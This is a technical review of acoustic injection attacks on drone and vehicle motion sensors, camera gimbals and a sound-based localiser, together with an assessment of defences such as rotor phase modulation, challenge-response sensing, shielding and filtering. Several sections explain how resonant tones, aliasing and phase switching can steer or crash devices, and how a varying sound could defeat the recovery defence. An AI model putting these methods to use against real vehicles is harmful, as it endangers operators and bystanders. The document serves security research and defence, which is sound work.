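Sound can affect a vehicle even if it has no microphone. Nearly every drone carries a gyroscope, which measures how fast the drone is turning, and an accelerometer, which measures acceleration and the pull of gravity. Both contain moving parts small enough for sound to shake. Using sound to make such sensors give false readings is called acoustic injection. A drone that locates itself by sound is also vulnerable, because it needs a gyroscope to stay level.

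### A small mass on springs

Manufacturers build these sensors into chips, a technology called MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems). In an accelerometer, a tiny mass $m$ hangs on springs of stiffness $k$. When the vehicle accelerates, the mass lags behind by a distance $d$, which the chip measures electrically. The springs then pull with a force $kd$, so the size of the acceleration is

$$a=\frac{kd}{m}.$$

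The chip measures only $d$. Anything else that moves the mass by the same distance produces the same reading.

A gyroscope works similarly, but the chip keeps its mass vibrating along one line at speed $v$. If the chip turns at a rate $\omega$, the mass also moves sideways, with an apparent acceleration of $2\omega v$. This is the Coriolis effect, which also makes a ball rolled across a merry-go-round seem to curve. The chip calculates the rate of turn from this sideways movement, so a sound that pushes the mass sideways registers as rotation.

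Ordinary sound hardly moves the mass. But like a swing, the mass has a natural frequency, and small pushes at that frequency build up into a large movement. This resonance explains why one pure tone can disturb a sensor when much louder noise at other frequencies does not. In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) note that accelerometers usually resonate within the range of human hearing and gyroscopes often above it. People nearby may therefore hear nothing during an attack on a gyroscope.

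The sound adds a false signal to the sensor's true reading. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) checked this in *WALNUT* by shaking an accelerometer 70 times a second on a vibrating platform while switching a resonant tone on and off. The output was the sum of the real movement and the false movement caused by the tone. A drone under attack therefore still senses its real tilt, but with a false tilt added.

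### Why a fast vibration can look like a slow turn

The mass may vibrate thousands of times a second, far faster than any drone can rock. Software could easily filter out such a fast signal if it appeared fast in the data, but the chip samples the movement too slowly to show its true speed.

Suppose the mass vibrates at 5,002 Hz and the chip takes 1,000 samples a second. Between two samples, the mass completes 5.002 cycles. The five whole cycles bring it back to where it was, so each sample finds it only 0.002 of a cycle further on. After 500 samples, or half a second, those small steps add up to one full cycle. The recorded signal therefore rises and falls twice a second, like a drone rocking in the wind. Engineers call this aliasing. In general, a vibration at frequency $F$, sampled $f_s$ times a second, appears at a frequency $\varepsilon$ given by

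$$F = n f_s + \varepsilon,$$

where $n$ is the whole number that makes $\varepsilon$ smallest.

A small error in the sampling clock can greatly change the false reading. If the chip in the example takes 1,000.4 samples a second, then five times that rate is exactly 5,002, and the false 2 Hz rocking becomes a constant false reading. Tu and colleagues show that a drift in the sampling rate changes the false frequency by $n$ times as much. Clocks drift as a device warms up, so an attacker who wants a steady false reading has to keep adjusting the tone. For the same reason, a tester who plays a tone for a few seconds may see different behaviour from one who plays it for ten minutes.

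Most chips are supposed to prevent aliasing with a low-pass filter, which removes fast vibrations before sampling. Trippel and colleagues found two ways this protection fails. Some filters let part of the resonant vibration through, and aliasing then turns it into a slow fluctuation. In other chips, the fault lies in the amplifier before the filter. A very large vibration exceeds the amplifier's range, so the amplifier cuts off the peaks. If it cuts the upper peaks more than the lower ones, the average is no longer zero. Even a perfect low-pass filter would then remove only the vibration and leave the shifted average, which looks like a constant acceleration.

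### Drones that fell, and the 40-metre figure

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 gyroscope models from four makers. They fixed each in an echo-free chamber, 10 cm below a consumer loudspeaker, and played single tones up to 30 kHz. Seven models resonated. On the worst-affected axis, the readings varied 31 times as much with the sound as without it.

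The other eight gyroscopes may still be vulnerable. The makers' data sheets list resonances for five of them that Son and colleagues could not find, even when they halved the gap between test tones to 50 Hz. A resonance can be narrower than that gap, and some of those listed may lie above the 30 kHz limit of the tests. A report that a gyroscope "did not resonate" therefore needs to include the spacing, frequency range and loudness of the test tones.

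Son and colleagues then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and mounted a small loudspeaker 10 cm above each gyroscope. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software compared the pilot's commands with the gyroscope's readings and adjusted the rotors to remove the difference, without checking whether the readings were plausible. When the sound started, the rotor commands jumped between their highest and lowest values and the drone dropped. In the flight they recorded in detail, the drone could climb again once the sound stopped.

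The second drone kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only on the axis that measures heading, which the drone also measured with a magnetometer (an electronic compass). To predict whether a resonance will cause a crash, a tester therefore has to know which axis it affects and whether the vehicle has another way of measuring the same movement.

The widely repeated range of 40 m comes from a calculation. Son and colleagues turned the volume down until the drone only just fell, at about 108.5 dB. They then assumed a source that produces 140 dB at 1 m. Sound from that source could lose 31.5 dB and still crash the drone, and it would lose that much over 37.58 m from spreading alone. Discover's *Sound Can Knock Drones Out of the Air* rounded this to about 40 m. The same calculation gives 16.78 cm for the loudspeaker that Son and colleagues used.

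The longer figure assumes that the source can reach 140 dB at the gyroscope's own resonance, which is much harder than reaching it at the pitch of a voice. It also assumes that the beam stays on a moving drone and that distant sound enters the frame as easily as sound from a speaker fixed just above the chip. The calculation leaves out air absorption, which at 20 kHz is very roughly half a decibel per metre and would shorten the range to about 16 m, though audible tones lose much less. The starting level is also uncertain, because Son and colleagues give 113 dB for their loudspeaker at full volume but 97 dB at resonance for the same drone, and the two are hard to reconcile. The 40 m figure is a reason to test at a distance, but it can't replace the test.

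### Choosing the false reading

Trippel and colleagues wanted to choose the error in a sensor's readings, whereas making a drone fall only requires a large one. They tested two samples each of 20 accelerometer models from five makers, again with a loudspeaker 10 cm away. Seventeen models gave false readings. Fifteen gave fluctuating ones and 13 gave constant ones, with many giving both. Five models from a single maker, all listed for automotive use, were least affected. Three of them showed no resonance, and the other two had false readings of no more than 0.15 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The most affected model was off by 7.9 g.

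To demonstrate control, Trippel and colleagues made the sensors' readings spell "WALNUT" when graphed. Using the filter flaw, they could keep this up for tens of seconds on sensors with steady sampling clocks but only a second or two on those with irregular clocks, so a more precise clock made this attack easier. The amplifier flaw had no such time limit, because it doesn't depend on when the chip takes its samples.

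They also used false readings to control whole devices. With a five-dollar loudspeaker, they added 3,000 steps an hour to a fitness tracker's count. In another test, an app drove a toy car according to the tilt of a phone, and they took over the steering by playing a music file through the phone's own speaker. This attack required no equipment near the victim, only a way to get the file played.

Gyroscopes pose a different problem for an attacker. A vehicle adds up the gyroscope's readings to find out how far it has turned, so a false reading that swings equally to both sides cancels out. Tu and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. One is to play the sound loudly while the false reading points in the desired direction and softly while it points the other way. If the false reading swings up to $A$, and the attacker silences the unwanted half completely, the average false rate of turn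 is

$$\frac{A}{\pi}\approx 0.32A.$$

The other way is to switch between two very close frequencies whenever the swing is about to change direction. Each switch reverses the swing, so both halves of the cycle push the same way and the average doubles to $2A/\pi$, or about $0.64A$.

Tu and colleagues tested the two methods on two different phones lying still. The volume method reached an average of 0.15 of the peak, about half the theoretical value, while the switching method reached 0.58. But the volume method produced a much larger false turn, 1,008 degrees in 25 seconds against 372, because the sound shook that phone's gyroscope about ten times as strongly. How well the sound couples into a device can therefore matter more than the design of the signal.

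Tu and colleagues tested 25 devices. They could steer 17, slightly influence two and only disrupt the operation of four, while the other two did not react. Ten of the 25 were devices that balance or stabilise something, including scooters, small robots and camera mounts. None was an aircraft. For these ten, the largest distance at which the sound had any effect ranged from 10 cm to 7.8 m, and steering worked at only about a half or a third of that distance. The researchers raised the scooters' wheels off the ground, so the tests show control over the motor but not what would happen to a rider.

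The attacker in these tests could not see the sensor's readings, so Tu and colleagues inferred them from the device's behaviour, such as the direction in which a motor sped up, and adjusted the sound by hand. This took between 10 and 60 seconds. A drone that reacts violently and falls within a second or two would leave an attacker little time to do this, so crashing a drone is probably much easier than steering one.

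### From motion sensors to pictures and positions

Many cameras also contain a gyroscope. When it senses a shake, the camera moves its lens or image sensor the other way to keep the picture sharp. If sound makes the gyroscope register a shake that isn't there, this correction blurs the picture. Ji, Cheng and colleagues used this effect in *Poltergeist* (2021) to attack object detectors, the programs that find and label things such as pedestrians in an image. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), which compares earlier attacks, says they worked with a loudspeaker and a smartphone.

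Suppose, for illustration, that an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 60 degrees, or 32 pixels per degree. If the stabiliser wrongly turns the view at 20 degrees per second during a 0.01-second exposure, every point smears over about 6 pixels. A nearby truck remains recognisable, but a distant pedestrian 15 pixels wide loses much of their outline.

Sound may also shake the camera itself. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026), a study of acoustic attacks on computer vision, describes vibration that moves a camera and interferes with its stabilisation. A tester who looks only at the gyroscope's readings could mistake this real movement for a false reading. Comparing the readings with an independent measurement of the camera's movement would distinguish the two.

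False readings can also make a vehicle miscalculate its position. Li and colleagues list *KITE* (2022), by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, as an attack on localisation, tested on a drone's flight controller with a loudspeaker and with a piezoelectric transducer, a small disc that vibrates when a voltage drives it. A vehicle that relies on its accelerometer for position adds up the readings twice, first to get speed and then distance, so a constant false acceleration $a$ causes a position error of $\tfrac12at^2$ after $t$ seconds. For a false 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of the pull of gravity, the error is 5 m after ten seconds and 20 m after twenty.

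The effect of this error depends on how often something else corrects the position. MicNest takes twenty measurements a second, so the same false acceleration would move the position estimate by only about a tenth of a millimetre between measurements, if each one also corrects the estimated speed. But a drone that falls back on its accelerometer when it loses its acoustic signal has no such correction, and an attacker could cause that loss by jamming the signal.

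### Banshee and the wrong target

Banshee, an attack Li and colleagues presented in 2026, makes a drone's camera follow the wrong person or car. Many drones carry the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount with its own gyroscope that keeps the view steady. When sound makes the gyroscope register a false turn to the right, the gimbal swings the camera left to compensate. Li and colleagues watch which way the gimbal moves and shift the sound by half a cycle whenever it starts to swing back, so the camera drifts in one direction.

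The drift disrupts the tracker, the software that follows a chosen target from one picture to the next. Trackers are designed for targets that move only a little between pictures. Some predict the target's next position and select whatever they detect closest to it, while others search for something that looks similar, but only near the last position. If the camera turns suddenly, everything in the view shifts, and a second person may appear just where the first should have been.

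The camera needs to turn only a little. Two people standing 2 m apart, seen side by side from 10 m away, are about 11 degrees apart. In Li and colleagues' simulation of one gimbal, the sound could turn the camera at up to 135 degrees per second, or 4.5 degrees per picture at 30 pictures a second. At that speed, the turn moves one person to the other's place in the image within two or three pictures. At 60 pictures a second, each step is half as large, and Li and colleagues found that the attack worked less well.

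They tested the attack in simulation, on a bench and in flight. The percentages below for the two bench tests are averages over the five trackers they tried.

| Test | How the sound reached the gimbal | Trials | Tracker followed the wrong target | Wrong target or no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Calculated from measurements with an attached transducer | 1,080 | 75.0% | 93.6% |
| Bench | Transducer attached to the gimbal | 50 | 78% | 98% |
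| Bench | Loudspeaker about 10 cm away | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| Flight, hovering at about 5 m | Transducer attached to the gimbal | 10 | 60% | 80% |

Published figures for the simulation differ. Li and colleagues' conference poster, *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, gives 98.3% in the summary and 96.1% in the main text. The full paper and the project's web page, *Banshee* (2026), both give 93.6%. The 93.6% figure is the one to use, since the full paper also breaks it down by tracker and gimbal. Those separate results average 93.2%, which is close enough to the overall figure.

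The 75.0% is better evidence of the attack than the 93.6%, because some trackers lose their target even without an attack. One tracker did so in 75% of trials in simulated strong wind. Li and colleagues call switching to the wrong target negligible without an attack, but another tracker did it in 17.6% of the windy trials. The rates under attack are still far higher for every tracker. The simulated attacker also had the advantage of a copy of the tracking method under attack. When Li and colleagues planned the attack using a different type of tracker, success fell from 94% to 78% in one case and from 61% to 50% in the other.

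### Attached to the drone, or playing from the ground

Li and colleagues report that 105 of their 110 physical trials succeeded (95.5%), but 100 of the 110 took place on a bench. In the ten flight trials, the tracker ended on the wrong person six times. With so few trials, the true rate in flight could plausibly lie between about 26% and 88%.

For the flight test, Li and colleagues fixed the attack equipment, a transducer and a motion sensor, to the drone's gimbal. In practice, someone would have to handle the drone beforehand to do this, perhaps while servicing it. With the rotors running, the attack worked against the commercial drone's own tracking software, whose details the researchers did not know. The test does not show that someone on the ground could do the same with a loudspeaker.

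They did test a loudspeaker, using a webcam to watch the gimbal, but the drone stood on a platform. The loudspeaker was about 10 cm below the gimbal and produced around 110 dB there. They conclude that an attacker does not need physical access, but the test supports this only for a stationary drone with a loudspeaker that close. To deliver 110 dB to a drone hovering 5 m up, a source on the ground would have to produce about 124 dB at 1 m, before accounting for any loss in the air, and keep its timing right while the drone moves.

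Li and colleagues suggest that long-range ultrasonic emitters or lasers could extend the attack beyond 100 m. A powerful laser pulse can create sound at a distance by heating the spot it hits, which expands suddenly and sends out a pressure wave. Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues tested this on commercial gyroscopes in *Threat Modeling Laser-Induced Acoustic Interference in Computer Vision-Assisted Vehicles*, and the background noise in the readings changed 300-fold. This was a first laboratory experiment, and it did not show that a laser could turn the camera on a flying drone in a chosen direction.

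### A flaw in the sensor or a flaw in the model

The attack by Shor and colleagues on a self-noise localiser also uses sound, but their microphones accurately record what reaches them, and the error arises in the neural network that turns the recordings into a position. In acoustic injection, the sensor's own reading is wrong, so the error reaches any software that relies on it.

| Attack | What the sound exploits | What the attacker needs to know | Tested on a flying drone? |
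|---|---|---|---|
| Shor and colleagues | The learned localiser | The network's weights and the room's acoustics | No, simulation only |
| Son and colleagues | Resonance in the gyroscope | The resonance | Yes, with a loudspeaker attached; one of two drones fell |
| Trippel and colleagues | Resonance, and a weak filter or amplifier | The resonance and, for the filter flaw, the sampling rate | No; separate sensors, a fitness tracker and a toy car |
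| Tu and colleagues | Resonance and aliasing | The resonance, and how the device is reacting | No; scooters, robots, camera mounts and phones |
| Li and colleagues | Resonance in the gimbal's gyroscope, then the tracker's assumptions | The gimbal's response and the positions of drone and targets | Yes, with a transducer attached; ten trials while hovering |

Banshee combines both approaches, and Li and colleagues also tested it without the optimisation. When they just turned the camera towards the wrong target as fast as the sound allowed, the attack still succeeded in 50.3% of simulated trials, compared with 72.9% for the full version. Most of the success therefore comes from the hardware flaw. There is no comparable figure for the attack on the localiser.

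The difference also affects how far a result applies to other vehicles. A sound designed for one trained network may fail against another, and a software update may stop it from working. Resonance is a property of the chip, so it may occur in any product that uses the same chip model. Trippel and colleagues found that both samples of each accelerometer behaved identically. All 12 samples of the gyroscope used in the drone that Son and colleagues crashed resonated within the same narrow frequency range, though not equally strongly. Updating the flight software does not remove the resonance, although it may change how the vehicle reacts. The casing and the way the chip is mounted also matter, so an assessor should test the complete vehicle even when results for the chip already exist.

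Testing the localiser cannot replace testing these sensors. Shor and colleagues limited their attacker to frequencies between 50 Hz and 2 kHz, but a gyroscope may resonate above the range of human hearing. A self-noise localiser's microphones might not record a tone that was bringing the drone down.

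## Defending by changing the vehicle's own sound

If a drone that locates itself by rotor noise turns all its rotors slightly later, its own sound reaches its microphones later, but the sound from an attacker's loudspeaker stays the same. Shor and colleagues use this difference to calculate the attacker's sound at each microphone and subtract it from the recording before localisation. The defence relies on rotor phase modulation, which Serussi and colleagues introduced to make localisation more accurate.

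This perturbation recovery requires no retraining, and the drone doesn't need to know where the loudspeaker is or how its sound travels through the room. But the drone has to make several recordings at one spot, and its own sound and the loudspeaker's both have to repeat exactly in each recording.

### Shifting one sound and not the other

Divide one cycle of the rotors into $T$ short time steps. Let $d(t)$ be the drone's own sound at one microphone, including echoes, when the rotors keep their normal timing. Let $\sigma(t)$ be the attacker's sound at the same microphone. If every rotor runs $j$ steps late, the drone's sound becomes $d(t-j)$. Its echoes are delayed copies of the same sound, so they shift by the same amount. The microphone therefore receives

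$$s(t;j)=d(t-j)+\sigma(t).$$

At step $j$ of this recording, the drone's contribution is $d(0)$, which is also its contribution at step 0 of a recording with normal timing. Subtracting one sample from the other removes it:

$$s(j;j)-s(0;0)=[d(0)+\sigma(j)]-[d(0)+\sigma(0)]=\sigma(j)-\sigma(0).$$

Repeating this for every delay gives a full cycle of the attacker's sound, with every value off by the same unknown number, $\sigma(0)$. Shor and colleagues set this number to zero.

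In an example cycle of four samples, the drone's own sound is (4, 1, −3, −2) and the attacker's is (1, 2, −1, −2). The microphone records only their sum.

| Rotor delay | Drone's own sound | Sum at the microphone | Sample used | Sample minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1, −3, −2 | 5, 3, −4, −4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2, 4, 1, −3 | −1, 6, 0, −5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | −3, −2, 4, 1 | −2, 0, 3, −1 | 3 | −2 |
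| 3 | 1, −3, −2, 4 | 2, −1, −3, 2 | 2 | −3 |

Each value in the recovered sound, (0, 1, −2, −3), is 1 too low. Subtracting it from the recording with normal timing leaves (5, 2, −2, −1), which is the drone's own sound with 1 added to each value.

The algorithm that Shor and colleagues print subtracts $s(t;0)$, the sample at the same time step, whereas their text subtracts $s(0;0)$. The text is right, because the algorithm's index cancels the attacker's sound and leaves only the drone's. In the example, a delay of 1 would give 6 − 3 = 3, the difference between the drone's own values of 4 and 1. The program presumably follows the text, since the recovery results are so good.

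### The unknown constant

Each microphone receives a different version of the attacker's sound, so each has its own unknown constant. To gauge how much these constants matter, Shor and colleagues multiplied typical values of $\sigma(0)$ around the room by the size of the estimated position's gradient. They conclude that the constants have little effect, because the products were typically several orders of magnitude smaller than the coordinates.

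They call this product an upper bound, but that depends on what they mean by the gradient's "infinity norm". If they mean its largest single entry, the product can be far too small, because the constant changes every sample at once and the effects can add up. For example, if the constant is 0.1 and each of a recording's 12,000 samples moves the estimate by 0.0001 m per unit of change, the largest entry times the constant is 0.00001 m, but the samples together could move the estimate by 0.12 m. If the norm is instead the sum of the entries' absolute values, the bound holds for small constants.

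The drone could avoid the question by calculating the constant. The attacker's sound is a sum of sine waves that each complete a whole number of cycles, so its samples average to zero, and a room's steady echoes don't change that. The average of the recovered values is therefore $-\sigma(0)$. In the example, (0, 1, −2, −3) has an average of −1, and subtracting it gives (1, 2, −1, −2), the attacker's exact sound. An attacker could hardly prevent this by adding a constant pressure, because ordinary loudspeakers can't produce one. Shor and colleagues suggest finding the constant by comparing sounds recovered at several places, which they leave to future work, but averaging looks simpler.

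### From 37.4% back to 5.7%

In the simulated apartment, the strongest attack raised the localiser's error from 4.87% to 37.4%, and recovery reduced it to 5.73%, removing about 97% of the error the attack had added. Across all 20 combinations of loudness limits, the error after recovery stayed between 5.68% and 5.73%. Shor and colleagues' error maps for the office and the smaller room also look nearly the same after recovery as they did without an attack.

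The algebra predicts a result like this because the simulated rotors follow their commands perfectly, the drone stays still and the attacker's sound never changes. The result confirms that the program works and that the unknown constant does little harm, but it is almost no evidence of how well a real drone could carry out the method.

The small remaining error is nearly the same for the weakest attack as for the strongest, even though their peak limits differ by a factor of 100. If the unknown constant caused this error, stronger attacks should leave more of it. Something in the recovery procedure itself therefore seems to add about 0.8 percentage points. This may be because the localiser receives sound made with a different rotor pattern from the one it learned, but Shor and colleagues don't explain it.

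It would be easy to test the recovery with no attack. If the error were still 5.7%, a drone that always used the defence would have about 17% more error than one that never used it. At the lowest loudness limits, which Shor and colleagues chose so that the attack would barely disturb the localiser, the recovery may do more harm than the attack. It would make sense to start the recovery only after detecting an attack.

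### Several seconds, or several minutes

Shor and colleagues say that recovering one attack sound takes several seconds. The rotor speed and sampling in Serussi and colleagues' simulation allow a rough check. A rotor turns once in 42.6 ms, and a recording has 1,025 time steps over eight turns, or about 128 per turn. If the cycle is one turn and the drone needs one recording for each delay, the total is

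$$128\times 42.6\ \text{ms}\approx 5.5\ \text{s}.$$

This agrees with "several seconds", but other readings of the set-up give much longer times.

| Cycle that the drone has to recover | Number of delays | Length of each recording | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, steps as in Serussi and colleagues | 128 | 42.6 ms | 5.5 seconds |
| One turn, finer steps | 1,500 | 42.6 ms | 64 seconds |
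| Eight turns, steps as in Serussi and colleagues | 1,025 | 341 ms | 5.8 minutes |
| Eight turns, finer steps | 12,000 | 341 ms | 68 minutes |

The finer steps come from the attack study, which uses 12,000 steps per recording. The table assumes these also cover eight turns. The localiser reduces them to 1,200 before using them, so the drone may not need to recover them all. But 128 steps per turn are too few for tones above about 1.5 kHz. To cover the attacker's full range up to 2 kHz, the drone would need at least 171 delays, which would take 7.3 seconds.

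The learned pattern of rotor offsets, which makes the localiser accurate, repeats only every eight turns. The drone could switch to steady rotors during the recovery and return to the pattern afterwards. This would keep the recovery to a few seconds, provided the attacker's sound repeats every turn.

All these times assume that the drone can record as soon as it has shifted its rotors. In a real room, the microphones would still pick up echoes of the earlier, unshifted sound. With a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds, which is typical of these simulated scenes, those echoes take 0.2 seconds to fall by 20 dB. Waiting that long after each shift would increase the 5.5-second time to about 31 seconds.

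A faster method seems possible, because the published one uses a single sample from each recording and ignores the rest. One recording with a delay of 1 already contains the change in the attacker's sound from each step to the next:

$$s(t;1)-s(t-1;0)=\sigma(t)-\sigma(t-1).$$

In the example, these changes are 6 − 5 = 1, 0 − 3 = −3 and −5 + 4 = −1. Adding them up gives the same values as before, 1, −2 and −3, but uses two recordings instead of four. For the simulated drone, two one-turn recordings and one wait for the echoes would take about 0.3 seconds. However, noise accumulates as the changes are added, and after 128 steps it would be about 16 times as strong as in a single recording. A few extra recordings with longer delays should reduce this problem. The same subtraction could also detect an attack, since the result would be close to zero if only the drone's own sound were present.

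Shor and colleagues don't discuss this shortcut, although the early version of their paper lists faster recovery as future work.

### Rotors that have to repeat exactly

The method assumes that all four propellers turn at the same constant speed. Sun and colleagues explain that a propeller's lift and the drag that twists the drone's body both grow with the square of the propeller's speed, and that neighbouring propellers turn in opposite directions so that their twisting forces cancel. A drone therefore runs its propellers at different speeds to correct for a gust or an off-centre load. If two propellers differ in speed by 1%, one gains a full turn on the other every 4.3 seconds, and their combined sound no longer repeats during a 5.5-second recovery.

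Even a small timing error can hide the attack. The highest rotor tone in the simulation completes six cycles per turn, so a rotor one degree out of place shifts the tone's phase by six degrees. The subtraction then leaves about 10% of the tone's amplitude. An attacker's sound 20 dB weaker than the tone also has 10% of the tone's amplitude, so the leftover tone would be as large as the sound the drone is trying to recover.

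Serussi and colleagues found that their localiser worked despite realistic errors in rotor timing, but they did not test this subtraction, which is more demanding. They acknowledge that a real flight controller must balance accurate timing against stable flight. The encoder on their test rig read the rotor's angle 128 times per turn, or once every 2.8 degrees.

The shifts could also disturb the flight. Adding one step of delay every turn would slow all the rotors by about 0.8% and reduce lift by about 1.5%. If nothing corrected this, the drone would sink about 2.3 m in 5.5 seconds. A flight controller would normally respond by speeding up the rotors, which would undo the delay. Mixing delays with advances would keep the average speed normal, but the controller would still need to work with the recovery procedure.

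Real rotor noise also has a part that never repeats. *Acoustic Beamforming for Object-relative Distance Estimation and Control in Unmanned Air Vehicles* describes motor and propeller noise as "highly random and complex". The subtraction can't remove this random part, so some of it ends up in the recovered attack. Averaging 100 recorded cycles at each delay would shrink the random part to a tenth, but recording would take 100 times as long.

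Recovery combines separate recordings, so it increases microphone noise even without random rotor noise. If the noise in each recording is independent, the cleaned signal has about 1.4 times the noise of a single recording. In Shor and colleagues' noise test, white noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gave an error of 8.1% without an attack. Judging by their results at neighbouring noise levels, 1.4 times that noise would raise the error to about 11%. This is only an estimate, because they report no recovery results with added noise.

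### Holding still to the centimetre

At 2 kHz, the top of the attacker's range, one wavelength is $343/2000 = 0.17$ m, and a quarter of that is 4.3 cm. If the drone drifts that far towards or away from the loudspeaker, the attacker's tone arrives a quarter of a cycle early or late, and the sound the drone recovered earlier no longer matches it.

If the drift is $x$ and the wavelength is $\lambda$, subtracting the old tone leaves

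$$2\left|\sin\frac{\pi x}{\lambda}\right|$$

times the original amplitude. For a quarter of a wavelength, this is 1.4, so the drone would be better off not subtracting anything. The break-even point is a sixth of a wavelength.

| Attacker's tone | Drift that leaves a tenth of the tone | Drift at which subtraction stops helping | Quarter wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 5.5 cm | 57 cm | 86 cm |
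| 500 Hz | 1.1 cm | 11 cm | 17 cm |
| 2 kHz | 0.3 cm | 2.9 cm | 4.3 cm |

A drift of 4.3 cm in 5.5 seconds is less than 1 cm per second, and the drone has to hover this steadily without the localiser, which is under attack. A downward-facing camera could help, but not in the dark, where locating a drone by sound is most useful.

If the drone drifts during the recovery, it causes a further error because each sample comes from a slightly different place. The echoes of the drone's own sound also change, and the subtraction wrongly counts that change as part of the attack.

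A recovered sound is also valid for only one position and heading. If the attack contained high tones, a drone in flight would need to recover the sound again every few centimetres. It would also need to do so after turning on the spot, because turning moves the microphones. Serussi and colleagues got their best accuracy by combining 64 headings, and a separate 5.5-second recovery for each would take almost six minutes.

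### An attacker who varies the sound

The defence works only against sounds that repeat in step with the rotors, a limit that Shor and colleagues set for their attacker. If an attacker ignores this limit, the drone may detect the sound but can't remove it by this method. A mismatch of only 0.1 Hz is enough to prevent removal, because the tone slips by more than half a cycle in 5.5 seconds and the last samples have the wrong sign compared with the first.

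Shor and colleagues tested only one loudspeaker, but they argue that the defence should also work against several. The sounds from all the loudspeakers combine at each microphone, and the method recovers that combined sound without separating its parts. This reasoning holds for loudspeakers that stay in place and repeat their sounds in sync, but two players with slightly different clocks would produce a combined sound that keeps changing.

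The paper also points out that an attacker can't react instantly to the defence, because sound takes time to travel and the attacker needs more time to work out the rotors' timing. But an attacker doesn't need to react if they prepare a sound that varies by itself.

In the four-sample example, if the attacker reverses the sign of the sound in every second recording, the samples used are 5, 2, 3 and 6. Removing their average, 4, gives the recovered sound, (1, −2, −1, 2). Subtracting this from the recording with normal timing gives (4, 5, −3, −6), while the drone's own sound is (4, 1, −3, −2). Two samples are correct, but the other two are wrong by 4, twice as much as before the defence. The attacker needs neither a microphone nor knowledge of when the drone shifts its rotors.

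Nobody seems to have tested whether a varying sound would mislead the localiser as badly as a fixed one. An attacker with the localiser's weights could search for two or more sounds that each cause a large error and switch between them at random. The faster recovery from two recordings would help against this, because the attacker would have to change the sound within a fraction of a second to disrupt the recovery.

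An attacker who reacts late can still succeed. If the drone increases the delay by one step at a time, an attacker who listens to the rotors can shift their own sound the same way, always one step behind. In the example, the samples used become 5, 6, 6 and 6, and the recovered sound is (0, 1, 1, 1). This is almost flat, so subtracting it removes almost none of the attack. A lag of two or three steps would make little difference over a long cycle, as long as it stayed constant.

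### Physical challenge and response

Making the shifts unpredictable would make the defence more like PyCRA, an older sensor-security scheme that Shoukry, Martin and colleagues first presented in 2015 and describe in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016). In PyCRA, a sensor that sends out its own signal changes it at random moments and checks whether what comes back changes accordingly. For example, if the sensor stops transmitting but still receives a strong signal, that signal must come from somewhere else. Lou and colleagues' SoundFence uses a simple form of this idea by randomly varying the time between ultrasonic pulses.

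The attacker in PyCRA's threat model may know how the scheme works and have unlimited computing power, but can't touch the sensor or predict the random changes. The attacker's equipment also takes some time to respond. Shoukry and colleagues add a "confusion phase", in which the sensor's signal is weak compared with the noise, so the attacker takes longer to notice a change and respond.

Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on the kind of magnetic sensor that measures wheel speed in cars, and on readers for radio-frequency identification tags. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, a false speed from one wheel sensor causes the anti-lock brakes to fail to prevent a skid, and the car leaves the road. They expect the scheme to work for ultrasound too, but didn't test it. Other researchers have since disputed that PyCRA is as robust and as widely applicable as its designers claim.

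The scheme works only for active sensors, which send out energy and measure the response. A self-noise localiser counts as one because it uses the sound of the drone's own rotors. The scheme can't be used with a ground microphone that listens for somebody else's drone, because the microphone's operator has no control over the sound.

A flying drone can't silence its rotors to check for an attacker, but it can change their timing. Shor and colleagues' published algorithm goes through the delays in order. If the drone used a secret random order instead, the same subtraction would still work, and an attacker who follows the rotors could no longer predict the next delay. But larger jumps between delays would be harder on the rotors and would disturb the old echoes more.

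Waiting for those echoes to fade also gives the attacker time to respond. If the drone waits 0.2 seconds, an attacker up to 34 m away can hear the change and answer it before the drone records, provided their equipment responds immediately. Recording sooner gives the attacker less time but leaves more of the old sound in the recording. A drone clamped to a stand and one loudspeaker placed at different distances would be enough to measure both effects.

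## Defending by filtering, retraining and cross-checking

Rotor phase modulation protects only a vehicle that can control and repeat its own sound. Designers can also weaken the attacker's sound before it reaches a sensor, remove it from the recording, train the localiser to withstand it, or reject the false position. Shor and colleagues tested none of these defences on their localiser, so most of the evidence for them comes from motion sensors, speech systems and radio direction finding.

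### Shielding and damping

Foam or a rigid cover around a gyroscope reduces the sound that reaches it. Each 20 dB of reduction divides the sound pressure by ten and, under the spreading rule, the attacker's range by ten too. A 20 dB reduction would therefore cut the 37.6 m range that Son and colleagues calculated for a very loud source to 3.8 m. Damping adds friction to the sensor's moving parts or its mount, so that small pushes build up less. Halving the build-up halves the false reading, the same effect as 6 dB of shielding.

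Both methods require changes to the hardware and have side effects. In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn that designers who shield a sensor have to consider heat. A soft mount can also let the gyroscope move differently from the frame, which makes the drone harder to control. Li and colleagues consider hardware defences for camera gimbals too costly to be practical except in future designs.

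A localiser's microphones can't have this protection, because a cover that blocked sound from the attacker's loudspeaker would also block the beacon or echoes the microphones have to receive.

### Why a low-pass filter may not save the drone

Trippel and colleagues suggested using better low-pass filters to defend against acoustic injection. Jeong and colleagues found that uneven sampling, called jitter, can defeat even a good digital filter.

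In their example, a flight controller reads a sensor 250 times a second, and a resonant vibration at 5,040 Hz shows up as a false 40 Hz signal. A filter that removes everything above 30 Hz would eliminate this signal if the readings were exactly 4 ms apart, but on a commercial drone the interval varied with a standard deviation of about 103 microseconds. A drone's own slow rocking barely changes in that time, while the 5,040 Hz vibration completes about half a cycle. The sensor is therefore read at almost random points in the vibration's cycle, which turns the 40 Hz signal into noise spread from 0 to 125 Hz, and the filter removes only the part above 30 Hz.

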